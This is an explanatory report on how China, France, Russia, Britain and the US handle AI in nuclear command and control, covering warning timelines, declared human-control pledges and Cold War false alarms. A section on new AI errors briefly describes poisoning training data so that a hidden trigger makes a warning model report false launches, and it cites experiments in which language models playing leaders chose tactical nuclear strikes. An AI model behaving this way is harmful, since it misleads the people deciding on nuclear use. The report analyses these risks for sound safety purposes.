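# Norms for AI in Nuclear Command and Control Among the Five Nuclear-Weapon States

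## What is nuclear command and control, and where can AI enter it?

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. It covers who may order their use, on what information and by what procedure. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are all modernising the equipment it depends on. Some of the new equipment will probably contain artificial intelligence, and some of the old equipment already contains AI, loosely defined. Diplomats and researchers have therefore begun to ask whether these five states could agree on which uses of AI to rule out and which to accept.

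Diplomats call the five states the P5 because they are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. They are also the only nuclear-weapon states recognised by the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which reserves that status for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Nearly every other country has joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state and renounced nuclear weapons. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and are outside the treaty. Article I forbids the five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone else or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state build them, and Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The parties can raise AI at their periodic review conferences, but the treaty does not address how a nuclear-weapon state should command its weapons.

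A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. New START was a treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces until it expired in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which may or may not be written into law. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. In *Nukes and AI*, a conversation recorded by ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director at the US National Security Council, declined to call this an agreement but said it showed that the two countries share an intent. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy,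 2026) found no legal framework that obliges nuclear-armed states to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves.

### Authority and the systems that carry it

Command and control, in the strict sense, is authority, such as a president's right to order a launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people through which a leader exercises that authority, including, for example, a radar in Greenland. Writers on the subject often blur the two. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) uses military planners' terms to distinguish them, calling command and control the ways and NC3 the means.

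The distinction matters for AI because a government can rebuild most of its NC3 without changing who decides. New software can also change what the leader sees, how soon, and with which options, while leaving the leader's formal authority intact. A promise about authority barely addresses such changes.

Some estimates put the American NC3 at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), which also cites a budget estimate of $154 billion to sustain and modernise it from 2025 through 2034. Engineers have added the parts one programme at a time since the 1950s, and together they must meet a requirement known as "always/never". The system must always carry out a launch that the President orders, even under attack, and must never permit a launch or detonation that the President has not ordered. Cortino and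 Murphy describe these as opposing outcomes. Any component that makes a launch quicker or easier, including AI, must also meet the "never" requirement.

### What the word "AI" covers

*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) distinguishes sharply between older and newer techniques because they fail in different ways. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which programmers write "if this, then that" instructions for each situation. Militaries have used such programs in NC3 since the Cold War, when they served in missile guidance and the logistics of launch orders. Early-warning systems were also partly automated. Rule-based programs work well in situations their rules cover but become unreliable in others.

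A machine-learning program extracts patterns from training data instead of following rules written by people. After training on enough labelled satellite photographs, for example, it can pick out a missile launcher in a new one. The most capable versions use deep learning, in which many layers of simple computing units adjust themselves during training. Even the designers of these systems usually cannot trace how an input led to an output. The systems also need a great deal of data, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. A model of how such a crisis unfolds therefore has few real cases to draw on.

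Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are deep-learning systems trained on enormous amounts of text. They can answer questions, summarise reports and recommend a course of action in ordinary language, but they sometimes produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. An AI agent can also carry out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools and networks. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, regards agents as an enormous risk to nuclear operations. He argues that enforcing limits on what an agent may do will be far harder than directing it towards a task.

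People who discuss AI in NC3 do not always mean the same items from this range, and this has already led to factual claims that appear to contradict each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists and officials. The participants counted rule-based programs as "classic AI" and concluded that the United States already uses it, for instance to merge data from several command centres for early warning. Three months after the report was published, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3.

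Much of the disagreement disappears if Shanahan meant only the newer techniques, but some remains. A background paper in the same workshop volume defines AI in this setting as machine learning and reports that the US military has used "narrow AI tools" for years on signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside NC3. Outsiders can't settle the matter from public documents.

A norm of "No AI in NC3" could be read as banning software that has run since the 1970s, or as banning only language models and agents. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control who spoke alongside Vaddi, called the phrase "profoundly wrong" as a summary of what American officials had in mind. They wanted to restrict AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire expects AI to spread through the rest of the system and to bring large benefits in early warning.

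### From detection to launch

The United States has published more about its procedure than the other four states, so outsiders can follow only the American chain of command in any detail.

Nuclear command and control begins with sensing. According to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch. The engines burn for four to seven minutes. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. Machine learning could help before a launch by searching satellite images for signs of preparation. Saltini also expects states to use AI to vet possible launches before a warning goes up the chain of command, because the volume of sensor data keeps growing.

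The next step is attack assessment, which means judging whether the data show a real attack, and of what size and origin. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Operators collect the sensor reports, combine them with intelligence, and confirm them by voice with the crews at the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, then judges whether an attack on North America is in progress. The procedure relies on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one is unlikely to look like an attack in both. AI could merge the two streams faster than people do and might help distinguish types of attack. But the streams would be less independent if a single model interpreted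 both, because a flaw in that model could distort both at once.

If the assessment points to an attack, officers connect the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference and describe what is happening and how sure they are. At this stage, AI could combine data from many sensors into a live picture, and a language model could draft the summary that an officer reads out. The software would have no authority, but it would influence which facts the President hears first and how they are worded.

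The President receives the options in the same conference. A military aide who stays close to the President carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The President can pick one or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative. AI could help write the plans in peacetime or compare courses of action during a crisis. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. Useful plans need large amounts of data on an adversary's forces and capabilities, and the participants wanted that data to come from observation rather than theory.

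In the United States, only the President can authorise a nuclear launch. Advisers may object, but the President needs no one's consent, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of launch authority. An AI system could recommend a decision or, in principle, make it in a leader's place. The Soviet Union went partway towards automating the decision with a "dead hand" system called Perimeter.

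The President authenticates the order by reading out codes from a personal card called the "biscuit". The codes prove who is speaking but don't show that the decision is sound. AI could add checks on the speaker's identity and the signal's integrity.

The order then goes out in coded messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. The messages travel over telephone lines, undersea cables, satellites and relay aircraft, and the Department of Defense expects nuclear explosions to disrupt some of these links for minutes to hours. The workshop participants thought AI might eventually help forces operate when communications fail. It would be useful for finding another route for a message, but alarming if that help meant acting without receiving one.

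Then the crews execute the order. American launch procedures take about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. It also notes that the President cannot take back the order once it has gone out, even if the warning turns out to be false. Automation at this stage is old, since missiles have long steered themselves by fixed rules. Newer AI could adjust targeting or, long before any crisis, predict which parts of a missile will need repair. Of the uses the workshop discussed, maintenance worried people least.

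### The time available

A missile launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine close to the American coast might take half that. To fire before the warheads land, the United States would have to complete every step within that time, from detecting the first infrared signal to launching a retaliatory missile. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

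A declassified 1975 Project RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles, the American land-based type, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. That leaves only roughly 23 minutes in total for detection, assessment, the conference and the decision if the attack comes from Russian soil, and about eight if it comes from a submarine.

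Ordering retaliation after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive is called launch under attack. The rationale is that land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows, so a president who waits could lose them in a large strike. Submarines at sea can probably survive and fire later, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so the deadline applies mainly to the land-based missiles. The United States wrote launch under attack, and the closely related launch on warning, into its war plans during the Carter and Reagan administrations. A president can decline to launch under attack.

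Critics and defenders have long disputed whether to keep the option. Critics argue that the time pressure could start a war by accident, and they point to several false warnings during the Cold War. Without the option, they say, a president would have to wait and would receive better information in the meantime. Defenders reply that the President can already choose to wait, that people are unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack, and that an adversary is easier to deter when both prompt and delayed responses are possible. The defenders are right that nothing compels a fast launch. Their second point is weaker because it depends on how ambiguous the signal looks to people with a few minutes to judge it, and new software in the warning system would change how it looks to them.

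This shortage of time is a large part of AI's appeal, because faster processing at the start of the chain could leave leaders more time to think at the end. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also raised the opposite worry, that quick machine analysis would push leaders to decide sooner. They noted that governments can gain decision time in other ways, including by changing doctrine. This last point seems stronger, because software might save only a few minutes of a half-hour deadline, while giving up launch under attack would remove the deadline. A government that did so would have to accept that it might lose its silo-based missiles.

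### Five different chains

The American arrangements do not fully apply to the other four states. The British prime minister and the French and Russian presidents hold the authority in their countries, while in China it runs through the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. Readiness differs even more. Russia and the United States keep land-based missiles that crews can fire within minutes. Britain relies on submarines alone and has said since the 1990s that they are normally at several days' notice to fire. France has submarines and aircraft but no silos, so it too has little reason to launch before an attack lands. China traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, although American officials believe this practice is changing.

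A British official and a Russian one could therefore both endorse "human control" while picturing different situations, one with days to consult and the other with minutes. Su and colleagues report that the term NC3 also differs in meaning between countries. In China it refers primarily to software and applications for technical command systems, whereas the American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and decision-making. If the two governments signed a statement about "AI in NC3", Washington would take it to cover an American early-warning radar, but Beijing might well not.

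## What have the five states already said and agreed?

All five states have now said publicly that people will keep control over their nuclear weapons, but in different words, on different dates, and never all in one document. The nearest thing to a common text on nuclear risk is their leaders' joint statement of 3 January 2022, which affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought but did not mention AI.

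### Britain, France and the United States

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), begins its account of the American discussion in April 2021. That month the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, urged Washington to affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

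A year later France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a wider promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper they submitted on 29 July, three days before an NPT review conference opened in New York. They undertook to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The words "informing and executing" mean that the promise covers the people and machines that provide a leader with information about what is happening, as well as those that carry out the order.

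The three governments called this long-standing policy, so they were not claiming to have given anything up. They did not mention AI, and the promise would apply equally to an old rule-based program. In the same list, they promised procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis. They presented the paper as a way of carrying out the January statement, but they also used it to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions", so Russia could hardly have endorsed it.

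A few weeks earlier, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, Britain had separately promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. This wording allows for AI in those systems. "Political control" also seems to describe the prime minister's authority more than the work of a warning crew, so the July paper probably commits Britain to more than its own strategy does.

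France's national documents cover who decides to use nuclear weapons. Its National Strategic Review of July 2025, reprinted in part in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), makes their use the sole responsibility of the President. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron, addressing European allies he had just invited to take part in nuclear exercises, ruled out sharing the decision, its planning or its conduct with other governments. The most recent French promise about warning and advice is in the 2022 working paper.

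The United States included the formula in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy. The review replaced "control and involvement" with a human "in the loop" and specified decisions by the President "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment", so the wording also covers an order to stop firing.

American officials use different language for conventional weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which took effect in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and deliberately avoids the word "loop". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped to draft it, argues that "loop" implies someone supervises a weapon until impact, which is often impossible. Saalman points out that two standards could complicate the rules for bombers and other platforms that carry both nuclear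 and conventional weapons.

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding practices that any government could endorse. The first version included the 2022 nuclear promise almost word for word, which opened the promise to a much larger group of countries. The version that governments endorsed from November 2023 omits the promise and contains no rule on nuclear weapons. Britain and France endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The promise may have been dropped because most of the countries the United States hoped would endorse the declaration have no nuclear weapons, and so no decisions about using them to control, but this is a guess.

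### China

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saalman connects this affirmation with the two governments' talks on AI that May. She considers the affirmation an advance because China's earlier papers on military AI had not specified which weapons they covered.

The sentence is close to what the American commission recommended in 2021. It is narrower than what the United States promised alongside its allies in 2022, because it does not mention informing or executing decisions. China has accepted only this narrower promise. The United States did not give up the wider one by affirming it, since a government can hold itself to more than a rival will accept.

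China's own texts are about military AI in general. In a position paper for the United Nations in December 2021, China wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. Being able to suspend a system is a weaker safeguard than having to approve its actions, because the system could still act by itself as long as someone was watching and could stop it. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

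In September 2024 China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action from that year's summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The document emphasised human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden, so Beijing probably did not object to the principle itself.

China's white paper of November 2025 returned to the general wording. The government wrote that military uses of AI should ensure that human beings take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". Saalman takes the return to "relevant" systems as a sign that China's posture is ambiguous and could change. She is right that the wording is vaguer, but China has not withdrawn the 2024 affirmation by leaving it out of a later paper. The white paper's passage on nuclear policy, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, does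 not mention AI. It describes a highly centralised command whose units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission.

### Russia

Participants at a Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 counted all of the five states except Russia as having made a political statement that humans should control nuclear decisions.

Russia has since made a commitment in its national report for the 2026 NPT review conference. Nikolai Sokov, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), dates the advance version to 2 March 2026. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, quotes Russia's undertaking to ensure "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the country's highest military and political leadership. In the quoted lines, Russia calls this approach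 an "absolute constant" amid technological progress. The commentator knew of no earlier Russian statement of the kind.

It seems fair to say that all five states have now publicly committed to a human role, and that Russia's commitment describes its own practice. Russia had opposed a General Assembly resolution on the subject only the previous autumn. The quoted lines refer to technology without naming AI, but excluding them for that reason would also mean excluding the 2022 working paper.

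Russia's deterrence policy of late 2024 states that the President decides on the use of nuclear weapons, and it lists conditions in which he might do so. One is the receipt of "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack against Russia or its allies. The policy does not explain who, or what, judges the data to be reliable. Russia's promise of "decisive human involvement" adds substantially to this earlier policy if it covers that judgement, but adds little if it covers only the President's order.

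### One attack assessment under each formula

| Date | States | Wording | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, UK, US | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes |
| October 2022 | US | A human "in the loop" for such actions, including when ending nuclear use | Yes |
| November 2024 | China, US | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
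| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Russia | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

Suppose infrared satellites detect a cluster of heat signatures. A language model combines them with radar tracks and intelligence reports and writes a short assessment that about forty missiles have been launched from a rival's territory, almost certainly in a real attack. An officer reads the assessment aloud in the emergency conference, and the leader orders retaliation.

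The decision satisfies the Biden–Xi formula because a human made it. It would still satisfy the formula even if nobody had checked the assessment and everything else the leader heard had come from the same model.

Under the 2022 formula, writing the assessment counts as an action that informs the decision, and it would be hard to argue that it was not critical, so a human has to control it. If the officer only read the text aloud, a human was involved but hardly in control. The claim of control is much stronger if the officer could see the original sensor reports, had time to compare them with the text and could correct or withhold it. The three governments did not specify which arrangement they meant. A government could also argue that the model's text was a convenience and that the critical information came from the crews' voice reports from the sensor sites.

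So both texts permit an AI-written assessment, but only the 2022 one attaches a condition. The word "executing" in the 2022 text would also cover software that, after the decision, chose the targets or altered the order on its way to the crews, but the 2024 text would not cover it.

China's wording in the white paper would cover the assessment only if the software that wrote it counts as part of a "relevant weapons system", which is hard to argue for a program that summarises data. Russia's wording covers the whole "field of nuclear weapons", but a Russian official could reasonably argue that the President's order was the decisive involvement. The only point all five states have clearly accepted is that a human makes the final choice. Only the three Western states have made a definite commitment about the information on which that choice depends.

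### American law and policy since 2023

In April and May 2023, members of both parties in Congress tried to turn the promise into law by introducing the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in the House and the Senate. It would have prohibited using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

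Congress did adopt a weaker measure in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The act makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of communications from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires positive human action. The policy covers the "executing" part of the 2022 formula but does not expressly cover "informing". A statement of policy is also easier to disregard than a ban on spending.

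The executive branch had gone further two months earlier, in October 2024, when the Biden White House issued a framework for AI in national security. Among other uses, the framework forbade removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. A later president can replace such a framework without Congress's approval, so it matters what the Trump administration has said since.

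The best evidence that the formula outlasted the change of president is testimony from March 2025. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, repeated the sentence from the 2022 review in full and added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Cotton was a Biden appointee, and President Trump had been in office for two months. According to Saalman, the administration published no posture review in 2025 that might have confirmed or replaced the sentence. She also notes that its 2025 AI Action Plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation, and takes this as a hint that American norms may be changing. But the plan's discussion of nuclear risk is about AI as a danger to national security, with little about who commands the American arsenal. The evidence that the administration has deliberately narrowed the formula is thin.

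Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, some of them from the executive branch, knew of no agreed guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3, and no method for comparing it with alternatives without AI. An engineer trying to apply the 2022 formula to a particular piece of software would therefore have had little guidance.

### What is already in use

In March 2026, Cotton's successor as commander said that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and enable the analysis and interpretation of vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted him that July in an Arms Control Association speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), which argued that AI in nuclear operations will make miscalculation more likely.

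The statement shows that the command depends on machine learning for some of its work, but not that machine learning assesses attacks or advises the President. Strategic Command has duties besides nuclear command, including electromagnetic warfare, and "vast data streams" could as easily mean intelligence gathered in peacetime as live warning data. A year earlier, Cotton told Congress that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that the gap was still open in March 2025. The 2026 statement does not make clear whether the command has since closed it.

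Outside analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described a slower pace in June 2026, telling War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and had used AI to support operations in Iran. Their example of progress on the nuclear side was cybersecurity for NC3.

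Scharre and Depp were comparing nuclear operations with the rest of the department, while the commander was describing his own organisation, so both accounts can be true. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop also supports the slower picture, because participants judged much of the American NC3 too old to run modern AI at all. That would still let the command adopt AI in offices and analysis centres long before it could do so in the warning and communications network.

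Saalman's list of American uses is longer, but many of them are not closely related to command. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, has a strategy for using AI in design, manufacturing, certification and stockpile inspection. National laboratories use OpenAI's models. She also lists equipment closer to NC3, including communications terminals for bomber crews, but says only that AI "may have been" or is being introduced there.

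Almost all claims about AI in China's command chain are inferences. The November 2025 white paper says that China is improving its strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but does not explain how. Saalman expects AI to help the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, sift data and pass on warnings quickly. She is judging what the technology would ostensibly offer and does not claim to have seen such a system in service.

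Her evidence on weapons and sensors is more specific. Drawing on technical, media and industry reports, she links AI to precision guidance in the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and to situational awareness and decision-making in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. The early-warning platforms matter most here because a Chinese leader would depend on them to learn of an attack. But software that helps a radar pick out a target is very different from software that judges whether a war has begun, and the reports do not establish how the two are connected in China.

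Chinese researchers have written a lot about AI in nuclear command and control, which can make China's armed forces seem further along than anyone can show. A researcher at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement, while others fear that opaque systems would confuse leaders in an emergency. Saalman finds that these writings draw heavily on Western research and American weapons. They are good evidence of what Chinese experts think about, but they reveal little about what the Rocket Force has installed.

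In official texts, the other three states explain who holds authority but reveal very little about software. Russia's deterrence policy requires centralised command and the constant readiness of part of its force. Neither requirement depends on AI, and Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", shows only that Moscow was once willing to automate a great deal with older methods. Britain's 2022 strategy leaves open the possibility of AI in strategic systems but gives no examples.

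France is renewing its submarines and missiles and has joined JEWEL, a European programme to detect missile launches from space. Macron did not link JEWEL to AI. If its operators start using machine learning to interpret the satellite data, and the results reach the French President in a crisis, the 2022 promise about "informing" would apply to a warning system that France shares with countries that never made that promise.

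## How could AI contribute to a mistaken launch or an escalation?

AI could contribute to a nuclear war even without the authority to launch weapons. It could mislead officers into believing an attack is under way, or it could recommend escalation in a crisis that might otherwise have ended peacefully. The best evidence on mistaken warnings comes from false alarms during the Cold War, when computers were far simpler than today's. The evidence on bad advice comes mostly from experiments in which language models play national leaders.

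### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960 an American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9%, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had picked up echoes from the moon. Officers quickly realised the report was false, and it probably helped that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing got into NORAD's live warning display. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, explains that the staff could not tell at first that the warning was false. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong, because the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles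 on their way but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and had detected none. The satellites showed no launches either. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the President aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

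The false alarms of June 1980 came from a worn-out computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command centres a count of incoming missiles. The count should have been all zeros, but the chip began replacing some of them with 2s. On 3 June a display at SAC showed two missiles and then 200, and within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

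In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter what had exposed the error. NORAD's own screen received its data separately and never showed an attack. At the other centres, the boards that displayed the computer's count also displayed radar and satellite signals, which showed no attack. The duty officers therefore suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Even so, they took 32 minutes to end their emergency conference, longer than a missile would take to arrive from Russia.

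Brown concluded that the human safeguards had worked well. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, examined the same documents but argues that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". By one account, NORAD reported about three minutes after the alarm began that no sensor had detected anything. A Senate report found that every command post was convinced the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still moved the discussion up to a more senior conference, which led an airborne command post to take off in the Pacific. Podvig attributes this to officers following checklists that had no entry for a display nobody trusted.

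Brown was right that nobody came close to ordering a launch. But Podvig's timeline shows that the officers were slow to act on what they already believed, and could be confident only because they had other data.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had only recently entered service reported that several missiles had left American territory. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation of the launch, decided that the alarm was false and reported this to his superiors. He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that he also distrusted the satellites, and that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

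Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) gives reasons to doubt the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. After a validated alarm, Soviet leaders could issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders gave the order itself. This wait was a further check, which a country gives up if it orders retaliation on warning data alone.

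### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would be wrong nearly every time it raised an alarm. The figures in the following calculation are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. Over a billion days, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its 10,099 alarms would be real.

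A second sensor with the same accuracy, and with errors independent of the first's, would detect 98 of the 99 attacks that the first detects. On each of the 10,000 days when the first sensor raises a false alarm, the second would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising one too, so both would be wrong together an average of only 0.1 times in a billion days. If both sensors raise an alarm, the attack is almost certainly real.

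This depends on the two sensors making separate mistakes, which they may not do if the same AI model interprets both.

| Sensors raising an alarm | Real attacks in a billion days | False alarms in a billion days | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 0.1 | About 99.9% |
| Two sensors, if a shared AI layer repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | About 2% |
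| Two sensors, if the layer repeats 1 in 100 | 98 | 100 | About 50% |

If two sensors rely on the same model, and the model repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms on the second, the second sensor is almost worthless as a check. Even if the model repeated only one in a hundred, two matching alarms would have no better than an even chance of being correct. The officers would still see two sensors in agreement and might reasonably feel as sure as if the sensors were independent.

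The assumed rate of false alarms, one day in 100,000 or about once in 274 years, is optimistic. NORAD's computers displayed false attacks on four days between November 1979 and June 1980.

The assumed chance of an attack matters just as much, and it would change in a crisis. If leaders thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that day, an alarm from a single sensor would be about 99% likely to be real. They would be right to take it more seriously than in quiet times if their estimate was sound, but overestimating the danger would also make them more likely to believe a false alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued that officers might have been jumpier if the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

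### How AI could introduce new errors

An AI model can raise a false alarm because someone has tampered with its data. An attacker could manipulate the live data, for example with decoys or with changes to an image that a person would not notice but that cause the model to misclassify it. An attacker could also poison the training data by adding altered examples. The trained model might then work normally until it encountered a particular pattern, which would cause it to report a nonexistent launch or miss a real one. Ordinary testing would probably not reveal this flaw unless the tests happened to include the pattern.

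A nuclear-armed rival would usually have little reason to fake an attack on a country, since the country might retaliate. A third party might, however, and a rival might want to hide a real launch or make officers stop trusting their own warning system. According to Podvig, the Senate report on the 1980 alarms already raised the last possibility, warning that an adversary could insert "stray and erroneous data" and cause enough confusion to make the whole system less effective.

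A model can also fail without tampering if it meets conditions that were missing from its training data. Something similar happened at Thule, where the radar system misidentified a real echo from the moon. NORAD's engineers had a similar problem in 1980. After the alarm on 3 June, they changed the computer program so that it would recognise the error if it came back. When a similar error occurred three days later, the program did not immediately identify it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

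Training a model to recognise a nuclear missile attack is especially hard because there are no recordings of a real one, so developers would have to use simulations. The false alarm of 1979 was itself caused by a simulated attack. A model trained on similar simulations might have reported it as real with great confidence, since it could have matched the training data almost perfectly.

Language models can also make mistakes that are well written and plausibly reasoned. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of rival countries and explain their reasoning. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Flash forecast that its opponent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, would avoid nuclear weapons for fear of Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority" and mobilise its conventional forces instead. On that same turn, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes.

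PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that during the 1980 false alarms, the number of missiles reported kept changing and the displays in different command posts did not always agree. These inconsistencies were among the best clues that the data were wrong, but a language model asked to summarise the data might have left them out or explained them away. Podvig also points out that a call to NORAD may not settle whether an attack is real if NORAD does not know how an AI system produced its assessment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make both problems worse.

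### Faster reactions on both sides

SAC started its bombers' engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy. Soviet observers could have mistaken this precaution for preparation for an attack. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked American officials whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and set off a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

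AI could speed up escalation between two countries. Suppose one country's software wrongly identifies something harmless as a launch, and the country prepares its bombers for take-off. Within a minute or two, the other country's software detects this activity and classifies it as preparation for a strike, so that country raises the readiness of its missiles. The first country's software detects the change and treats it as confirmation of the original warning. Only the first warning was false, because the later ones were based on real military activity.

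In 1979 the Americans needed nearly six minutes to dismiss the false warning. They had that time partly because the Soviets did not react. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent a secret complaint to Carter five days later, after the American press had reported the incident. If both sides could have detected and answered each other's precautions within those six minutes, the Americans would have had to interpret the Soviet response while still checking their own data.

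Faster software could also find the original error sooner. But a country that fears losing its missiles will be tempted to use the time saved to act first.

### Language models in simulated crises

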